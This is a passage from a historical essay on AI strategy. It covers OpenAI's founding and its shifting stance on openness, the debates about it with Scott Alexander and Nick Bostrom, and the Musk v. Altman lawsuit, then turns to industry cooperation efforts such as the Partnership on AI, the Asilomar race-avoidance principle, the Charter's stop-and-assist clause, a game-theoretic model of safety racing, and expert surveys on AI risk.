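OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer. It strongly encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. According to OpenAI (2015), donors had committed $1 billion, but the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk had asked for the $1 billion figure because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave $38 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

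A small change in wording shows how unsettled the OpenAI founders' position was. On 8 December 2015, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts about spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible" that did not mention safety. Three days later, the announcement said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) preserved that version, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

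OpenAI's founders argued that a strong competitor would keep Google from controlling AGI alone, and that if everyone had powerful AI, the well-meaning majority could restrain anyone who used it to do harm. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as good people, who are the majority, collectively contain the rest. He thought it would be much worse if a single AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

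These arguments depend on different assumptions. A company can compete with Google while keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI later did. Google could have published all its methods and still dominated, because it had more computers and data than anyone else. The argument about monopoly works only if the new competitor can keep up and doesn't become a monopolist itself. The argument about misuse works only if defenders with AI can stop attackers with AI, and if the AIs obey their users.

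### Helping the careless

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the argument about misuse in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that Levy, Musk and Altman had all discussed who would use a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". He argued that anyone who managed to control the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, would already have solved the control problem that worried Bostrom.

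Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

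The damage depends on how fast AI improves. Alexander granted that if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it, there would be many similar AIs, people could adjust them along the way, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers could build something as intelligent as a cow, they might only need to simulate more neurons to make it smarter.

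This last point partly weakens his argument. If the final steps mostly take more neurons, they mostly take more computers, and an amateur who downloads the plans won't have enough. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also stressed how much computing human-level AI would need when he defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Publication would still help a careless company or government that had the computers but lacked the ideas.

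Alexander also doubted that monopoly was bad enough to justify the risk. He argued that if AI advanced slowly, the government would notice a company becoming too powerful and could break it up. If AI advanced so fast that a company could defeat the US military before anyone reacted, the technology would be far too dangerous to give away. He did not address the possibility that a few companies might gain power lawfully over many years, without giving a government an obvious moment to step in.

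The argument about monopoly had critics. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on a rationalist forum, argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would be without a race. The 2013 race model supports this, because its leading team takes fewer precautions when the second team is close behind. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who later attended Asilomar, asked who would get to define the "good outcome for all" that OpenAI promised. In remarks carried by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), he added that things could still go wrong without the profit motive.

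Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was already intensifying, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to get safety research done. The founders' emails partly support this idea, since they show that the founders believed they were joining a race already under way and that Google was winning it.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

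In August 2016, Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about openness within the AI safety community as well as outside it. Bostrom gave the subject its most careful treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in a journal in 2017. He thanked DeepMind's three founders for their comments but did not thank any of OpenAI's founders.

Bostrom began with the near future, where he thought almost any increase in openness was good because letting another person use existing software costs very little. The benefit would be small, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their research. Over a longer period, forcing every company to share its work might discourage investment, but a laboratory that chose to share out of altruism would mostly avoid this problem. Sharing would probably speed up AI development, which Bostrom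 expected to do more good than harm for some time.

He considered two long-term problems. The first is alignment, which he called the control problem. The second, the political problem, is how to get the people or institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good.

Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety research was likely to be fairly open anyway, so extra openness would mostly speed up the rest of AI. But people alive now would gain if superintelligence arrived sooner and cured diseases, since almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year. Bostrom thought all these effects were modest, because openness would not change the arrival date much.

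He was much more concerned about a tighter race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front when superintelligence comes within reach. Like the supporters of a single project, he feared that a leader in a close race could not pause for the six months it might need to finish its safety work. It also could not use a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, though a leader with a large advantage could accept that handicap for a while.

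More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. For example, if each team independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three teams and 88 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom accepted that openness made it less likely that a small group would capture the benefits of AI. But he thought equal access to algorithms would make computing power more important, which would favour the already rich or powerful. He also thought openness would make a singleton less likely, which he considered a drawback. If some future technology, such as a cheap engineered organism, makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers may not survive it.

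He also did not accept that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AIs that different developers build from the same published code might also share a flaw and fail together.

There were benefits on the other side. Outsiders could study the most advanced systems and might see dangers that the developers had talked themselves out of seeing. Developers who expected to share in the benefits of AI whoever built it would have less reason to race. This led Bostrom to judge each kind of openness separately:

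| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and knowledge of risks | Other developers can use and improve them | Details may reveal how to build more capable systems |
| Goals and governance | Rivals and the public can decide whether to trust the project | Little |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society has more time to prepare | Rivals may race harder |
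| Algorithms and source code | More people can use AI sooner | The final race becomes closer |

A developer could try to avoid the danger in the last row by publishing while AGI is distant and stopping as it gets near. But Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share AGI later, and that guarantee was a main reason for wanting openness.

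### Less open in private

OpenAI's founders had already decided to stop publishing eventually. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with overwhelming amounts of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

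Sutskever's reply all but abandoned the argument about misuse, because if OpenAI kept its methods secret, ordinary people would have AIs of their own to stop Dr. Evil only on whatever terms OpenAI chose to offer. The founders were partly open about the change. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a *Wired* fact-checker, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology.

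OpenAI's founders still believed the argument about monopoly, and it made them anxious. The day after the launch, OpenAI had raised each founding researcher's pay by $100,000 because it expected DeepMind to make them large counteroffers. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

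### Money and control in 2017

Keeping up with DeepMind required far more computing power than the founders had expected. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which conflicted with the idea of spreading AI evenly.

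The founders began to plan a company that could take investors' money. Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all favoured it, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the correspondence to rebut Musk's later lawsuit. They disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". As the board grew to 16 members, he would appoint four of them.

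On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this was not good enough, because the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They warned that he might decide to keep that control once the company was close to AGI, whatever he intended now. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and thought it a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk do the same. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

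The letter exposed the main weakness in the argument about monopoly. A competitor would need enormous sums to match Google, and anyone who provided that much money could ask for control in return. DeepMind's founders had faced the same problem when they sold their company.

### Musk's departure and the for-profit arm

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, gave a new reason to doubt that openness would weaken Google. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been about $250 million, not counting computing power. Karpathy wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not match that, and that if it kept publishing it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance at once and use it on a much larger scale. Alexander had argued that openness helped the most careless developer, and Karpathy's argument added that it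 might also help the richest, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to restrain.

Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and wanted to attach it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Brockman answered by asking for a major expansion of OpenAI and more work on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. The team refused the Tesla plan, and Musk left the board in February. In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI promised not to race a safety-conscious project to the finish and warned that security concerns would reduce how much it published.

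OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. The nonprofit's board would control it, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and Musk complained publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

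The cap was a serious attempt to keep the idea that everyone should benefit. But it did not put the technology itself in more hands, and the public would get its share of the money only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale no company had ever reached.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, about a year after founding his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using money he gave for a public purpose for private gain. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk testified that he had accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he argued the only way to prevent AI from "killing us all" was to deny it to anyone who hoped to profit from it, and that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit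 company.

Brockman's private notes from November 2017 were the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. He and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a company that can make a profit while pursuing a public benefit. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." PC Gamer concluded from the exhibits that Musk had a point, and the notes do support the claim that the founders were not candid with him. They don't show that Musk wanted OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit. He had suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit as early as November 2015, and two years later he had a for-profit company registered for the purpose.

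On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The finding implies that he knew of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he went to court. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so they never had to weigh the substance of his claims. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

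The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken one. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came without conditions. A trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said the case also left open how far a nonprofit may restructure itself after making commitments to donors and the public. It remains unclear whether a court would hold future founders to a promise to share AGI with everyone.

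## The view that rivals could agree not to race

OpenAI's founders tried to restrain Google by competing with it. Between 2016 and 2019, others in the network and some OpenAI staff hoped that competitors could agree on how careful to be while still competing on everything else. They began with the idea that every developer loses from a disaster. In the 2013 race model, even two bitter enemies would both be better off taking every precaution than racing. They would therefore gain a lot from an agreement if each could trust the other to keep it or check that it did.

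### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Its co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had both helped plan the Puerto Rico meeting. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each company would have one seat on a ten-member board and that academics and nonprofits would have the rest. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) hoped the partnership would break down barriers between the companies' AI teams.

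The safety community soon joined the Partnership on AI. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) named Dario Amodei as OpenAI's representative. In May 2017 the partnership admitted 22 more organisations, including FHI, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF. It added another 21 later that year, including FLI and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. By 2024 it had 128 partners in 16 countries, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025).

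The Partnership on AI could require very little of its members. Its *Tenets* are eight statements that members "endeavor to uphold". One is about making AI research robust and trustworthy, and another is about creating "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists. None of the eight mentions racing, and none is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a member has broken it. Suleyman and Horvitz told journalists that the Partnership was not a regulator and would not punish a company that violated its ethics, according to Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership*. The founders also said it would not lobby governments, so it would not ask them to punish violations either.

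The Partnership did produce guidance that some members used. According to its own *Progress Through Partnership*, in 2021 it published norms for releasing AI research, which Meta cited when it released a large language model the next year. In 2023 it added guidance on deploying such models safely. But Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 after a year as a member, writing that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now mainly wanted bans on technologies such as facial recognition, so it was not judging whether the Partnership could prevent a race. Still, the Partnership can only make recommendations, so a complaint like this is to be expected.

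The Partnership on AI also lost its only Chinese member, Baidu. The company reportedly left because of the membership fee and its own finances, though Knight's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* noted that relations between the US and China were getting worse. In 2026 the Partnership announced a yearly report on the field's progress, because its second decade would need "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept".

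### The Asilomar principle

The fifth of the 23 principles from the January 2017 Asilomar conference, "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (quoted in the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles*, 2023). In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) explained that the principle was needed because whoever makes a breakthrough first gains money, prestige and market power.

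The signatories included Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, and research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). California's legislature endorsed them unanimously in August 2018. This was impressive support for the principle that competitors should work together, and Musk signed despite his distrust of DeepMind.

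However, the sentence was easy to sign. People signed as individuals, and a research director's signature does not bind the company. The industry also had no common safety standards in 2017 by which to judge whether a team was cutting corners. Hassabis and Musk could each sincerely support the principle while believing that it was needed to restrain the other.

### OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

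OpenAI made a far more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and was concerned that the last stage of building it might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

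An agreement not to race would address the cause of the problem in the 2013 model, where a leader cuts precautions because a rival is close behind. If there are only two teams and the second drops out, the leader has no reason to hurry and takes every precaution.

OpenAI neither defined "value-aligned" nor named an outside judge, so presumably OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualified, when it had the most to lose by saying yes. In 2018, DeepMind was the project most likely to build AGI first, and OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. People who believed that could conclude in good faith that the clause did not cover their main competitor.

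The suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is also harder to apply than it sounds. A project that only just meets this condition will still have no AGI after two years in nearly half of cases, so OpenAI might stand aside for a project that fails. OpenAI would also have to estimate the chance from outside, when the other project might be hiding or exaggerating its progress. Given the same evidence, one competent forecaster could easily estimate 40 per cent and another 60.

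Suppose the forecasters agree, and give OpenAI and its rival a 60 per cent chance each. The clause applies only if the other project gets close first, so OpenAI could reasonably say that it was not behind and keep competing. Bostrom feared this kind of neck-and-neck race most, and it is also where the clause gives the least guidance.

A rival could not rely on this promise, because to slow down safely it would need to know beforehand that OpenAI would stop, and OpenAI had committed only to negotiating when the time came. Nobody could penalise OpenAI for refusing, and OpenAI could rewrite the Charter. From 2019 it also had investors who hoped for large returns, which they would probably not get if OpenAI assisted a competitor. The clause did give employees and critics something to quote back at OpenAI's managers. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited it, together with the cap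 on investors' profits, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But in April, Altman (2026) published five new principles, in *Our principles*, that leave the promise out. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles, rather than the Charter's, as the guide to its work. The promise has therefore lapsed in practice, though OpenAI has not announced its repeal.

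There is no public sign that OpenAI ever invoked the clause. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated purpose, would be an obvious candidate for assistance, but the two companies compete fiercely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* took a different approach and proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become.

### Safety as a collective action problem

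Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then working at OpenAI, made the fullest case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They began by asking why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

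These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network for safety, and even its makers may not understand it well. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a disaster could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Regulators lack technical knowledge, and companies can move abroad. If AI improves suddenly, a company might gain so much power that it no longer has to worry about customers or lawsuits.

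Competition makes matters worse, because a company that spends less on safety gets ahead in the race and pushes its rivals to do the same. Askell and her co-authors called this a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete on price, features and research. This matters legally because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from colluding against their customers.

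Brundage had earlier criticised race models for assuming that safety slows a developer down. Askell and colleagues were more careful in the 2019 paper. They acknowledged that companies entering a market later often do better than the first, because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Developers have much less reason to cut safety when being first brings little advantage. Askell and colleagues presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

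### Two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how their argument works. Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both are careful or both are careless, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careless, it wins 80 per cent of the time. A careful winner's AI is safe, while a careless winner's has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing.

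Askell and colleagues used these letters for the four possible payoffs. The last column adds an average penalty of 17 for carelessness.

| This developer | Its rival | Letter | Payoff | Payoff with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | a | 50 | 50 |
| Careful | Careless | b | 20 | 20 |
| Careless | Careful | c | 64 | 47 |
| Careless | Careless | d | 40 | 23 |

If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Without the penalty, this is never true, because a careless developer gets 64 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 20 against a careless one. Both developers therefore end up with 40, when each could have had 50 if both had been careful. Trust alone doesn't help, because even a developer certain that its rival will be careful gains 14 by cheating.

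With the penalty, a developer should be careful if p is more than 1/2. Two careful developers now have no reason to change, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual carelessness is also an equilibrium, because a developer that becomes careful alone drops from 23 to 20. The outcome therefore depends on whether the developers trust each other to be careful. A penalty above 20 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, and one below 14 would achieve nothing. These are average costs, so if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be twice as large.

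Fear of a disaster can deter cheating just as a fine can. Even without a penalty, two careful developers have no reason to cheat if a careless winner would cause a disaster more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Above 60 per cent, each would be careful even against a careless rival. Cooperation is therefore hardest when one or both developers think the danger is real but modest.

Askell and colleagues drew out five factors that make cooperation likelier:

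- **High trust:** each developer thinks the other will probably cooperate, so p is high.
- **Shared upside:** mutual care pays well (a is high), perhaps because customers will pay more for safe products.
- **Low exposure:** a developer that is careful alone does not lose much, so b is not too low.
- **Low advantage:** cheating a careful rival brings little gain, so c is low. Fines and lawsuits help here.
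- **Shared downside:** mutual carelessness is bad for both, so d is low.

A footnote in the paper swaps b and c, but the main text has them the right way round.

Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War. The dispute was over permitted uses, not safety testing, but it showed other developers the risk of holding out alone.

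### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues first proposed correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that safety problems can wait or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. They also warned against needlessly hostile talk about AI development, because distrust tends to produce more distrust. They thought the Asilomar principles were useful because signing a public statement lets each party see that the others share its concern, though they admitted that such commitments were still abstract.

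Their second strategy was joint research on problems such as building shared safety datasets, proving that systems have the properties they should, and defending against fake media. This would produce useful results and let competitors get to know one another's work, but it would have to comply with antitrust law and protect trade secrets.

The third was to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. Companies could explain how they decide what to release, let visitors into their laboratories, or pay people who find faults in their systems. Askell and colleagues preferred to increase openness step by step, so that nobody would risk much at any one stage. They pointed to OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2, a language model, as an experiment in responsible publication. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 had been misplaced but had led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing AI in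 stages.

Finally, they wanted rewards for keeping to high standards and punishments for falling short. These might be praise or criticism, money, legal penalties, or AI-specific incentives such as early access to the newest computing hardware. This strategy is the most likely to change the result in the two-developer example, because the other three work largely through trust and information, and even complete trust would not remove the gain of 14 from cheating. It would also be the hardest for companies to carry out by themselves.

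### When a promise begins to cost something

An obvious objection is that companies will keep an unenforced promise only while they lose little by doing so. Askell and colleagues replied that a real race would have many rounds, and that a company that cheats in one can expect its rivals to retaliate in the next. Suppose the two developers repeat their game with each new generation of AI, an accident ruins only that generation's prize, and each responds to the other's cheating by being careless in every later round. A developer that cheats then gains 14 once and loses 10 in every later round. Cooperation can last without any fine if the chance of another round is always at least 58 per cent.

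That answer works well for ordinary commercial products but poorly for the final stage before AGI, when a developer may expect no further rounds that matter. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. The Charter's clause was written specifically for that final stage.

They also argued that the people who run and staff companies care about more than profit, and that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them so. Employees at technology companies had already shown they cared about the social effects of their work, but their concern protects safety only as long as they can influence the decision.

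Askell and colleagues largely accepted the objection about enforcement. They compared two attempts at self-regulation in the United States, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. They suggested that this may be because the institute has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The Partnership on AI, the Asilomar principle and the Charter had no such regulator behind them.

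A regulator would also need to know when a company had broken an agreement. Askell and colleagues admitted that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that a company might neglect safety without meaning to. If the agreement used terms as loose as "corner-cutting" and "value-aligned", a company could break it and honestly deny having done so.

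## The view that the danger was remote or the race talk harmful

Supporters of a single project, of broad access and of agreements between rivals disagreed about how to develop AGI safely, but all thought the danger was worth acting on now. Most AI researchers in the mid-2010s thought they had more urgent problems. Some people who did fear advanced AI thought that talking about a race would help cause one. Other critics complained that speculation about future machines drew money and attention away from people whom existing systems were harming.

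### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, a month after the Puerto Rico meeting, a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the fears of Musk and Hawking. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists there might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

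Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was distant. Translation programs had by then processed nearly all the texts that exist in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that matching them would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas". When he wrote out his Mars comparison himself, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people hadn't even landed on the planet yet.

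He was much more worried about jobs. In March 2017, two months after speaking at Asilomar, he repeated the Mars comparison and said people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious issue of job displacement, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

Members of an online forum discussed the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). They objected that the comparison assumed its conclusion, because Ng had picked a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on. One member also cited the milder view of Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer at Facebook. LeCun agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, but he thought that until then people should talk about them and not act.

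The claim that nobody could work productively on the subject lasted about a year, until *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described several problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Ng could still reply that solving them would do little to help control a machine built on ideas nobody had thought of yet.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had sat with Ng on the 2009 AAAI panel, attacked the scenario itself. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he wrote that the popular fear is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be extremely good at a task without having wishes of its own. He also thought people exaggerated what deep learning could do. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he pointed out that DeepMind's Go program had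 learned from 30 million positions, while a student preparing for a school exam has far less data.

The point about autonomy is true of a Go program, but Bostrom's paperclip factory also has no wishes, only the goal that people gave it. Etzioni's distinction is less reassuring now that developers have gone beyond systems that answer questions and built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers want them.

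In 2016 Etzioni set out to test what experts believed. The best-known figures came from a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. There was good reason to check these figures, because only 31 per cent of the people asked had replied, but the rate was 64 per cent among those from a conference on AGI, who tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

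At Etzioni's request, AAAI sent one question to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for researchers with a long record of important work. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
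| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that Etzioni's survey had not asked whether AI was a threat, whereas an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the highly cited researchers who replied to the earlier survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and was surprised to be counted among the unworried.

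Dafoe and Russell also denied that Bostrom's case depended on superintelligence coming soon. They argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore climate change too. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. They answered the complaint that pessimists forget AI's benefits by saying that cheap electricity is no reason for nuclear engineers to stop studying meltdowns.

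They were right about the main point, because Etzioni's question could not show whether anyone was worried. But the headline they suggested, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", was nearly as loose. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, so Russell, who wanted work to start at once, and someone who shared Ng's view would have chosen the same answer.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the rest.

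Other senior researchers shared his view. The 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which he co-wrote, stated that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell was surprised that AI researchers themselves were now claiming that superintelligent AI was impossible.

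### What researchers believed in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues were already collecting better evidence for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied. Several of the surveyors worked at FHI, and FLI provided some of their funding, so they had reason to fear that worried researchers would be more likely to respond. They therefore left the survey's subject out of the invitation.

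The survey asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance within nine years and an even chance within 45. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected an even chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. These dates are uncertain. When the survey asked some respondents about automating every occupation, which ought to be much the same thing, the forecast for an even chance rose to about 120 years.

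Respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's argument about the danger of giving a very capable machine the wrong objective. About 70 per cent thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Only about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. The typical machine learning researcher therefore agreed with LeCun that the problem was real but could wait.

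Support for safety research in general was broader. Nearly half of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. AI Impacts welcomed the result in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* because it had been hard to tell whether the researchers who spoke up about AI risk were only a loud minority.

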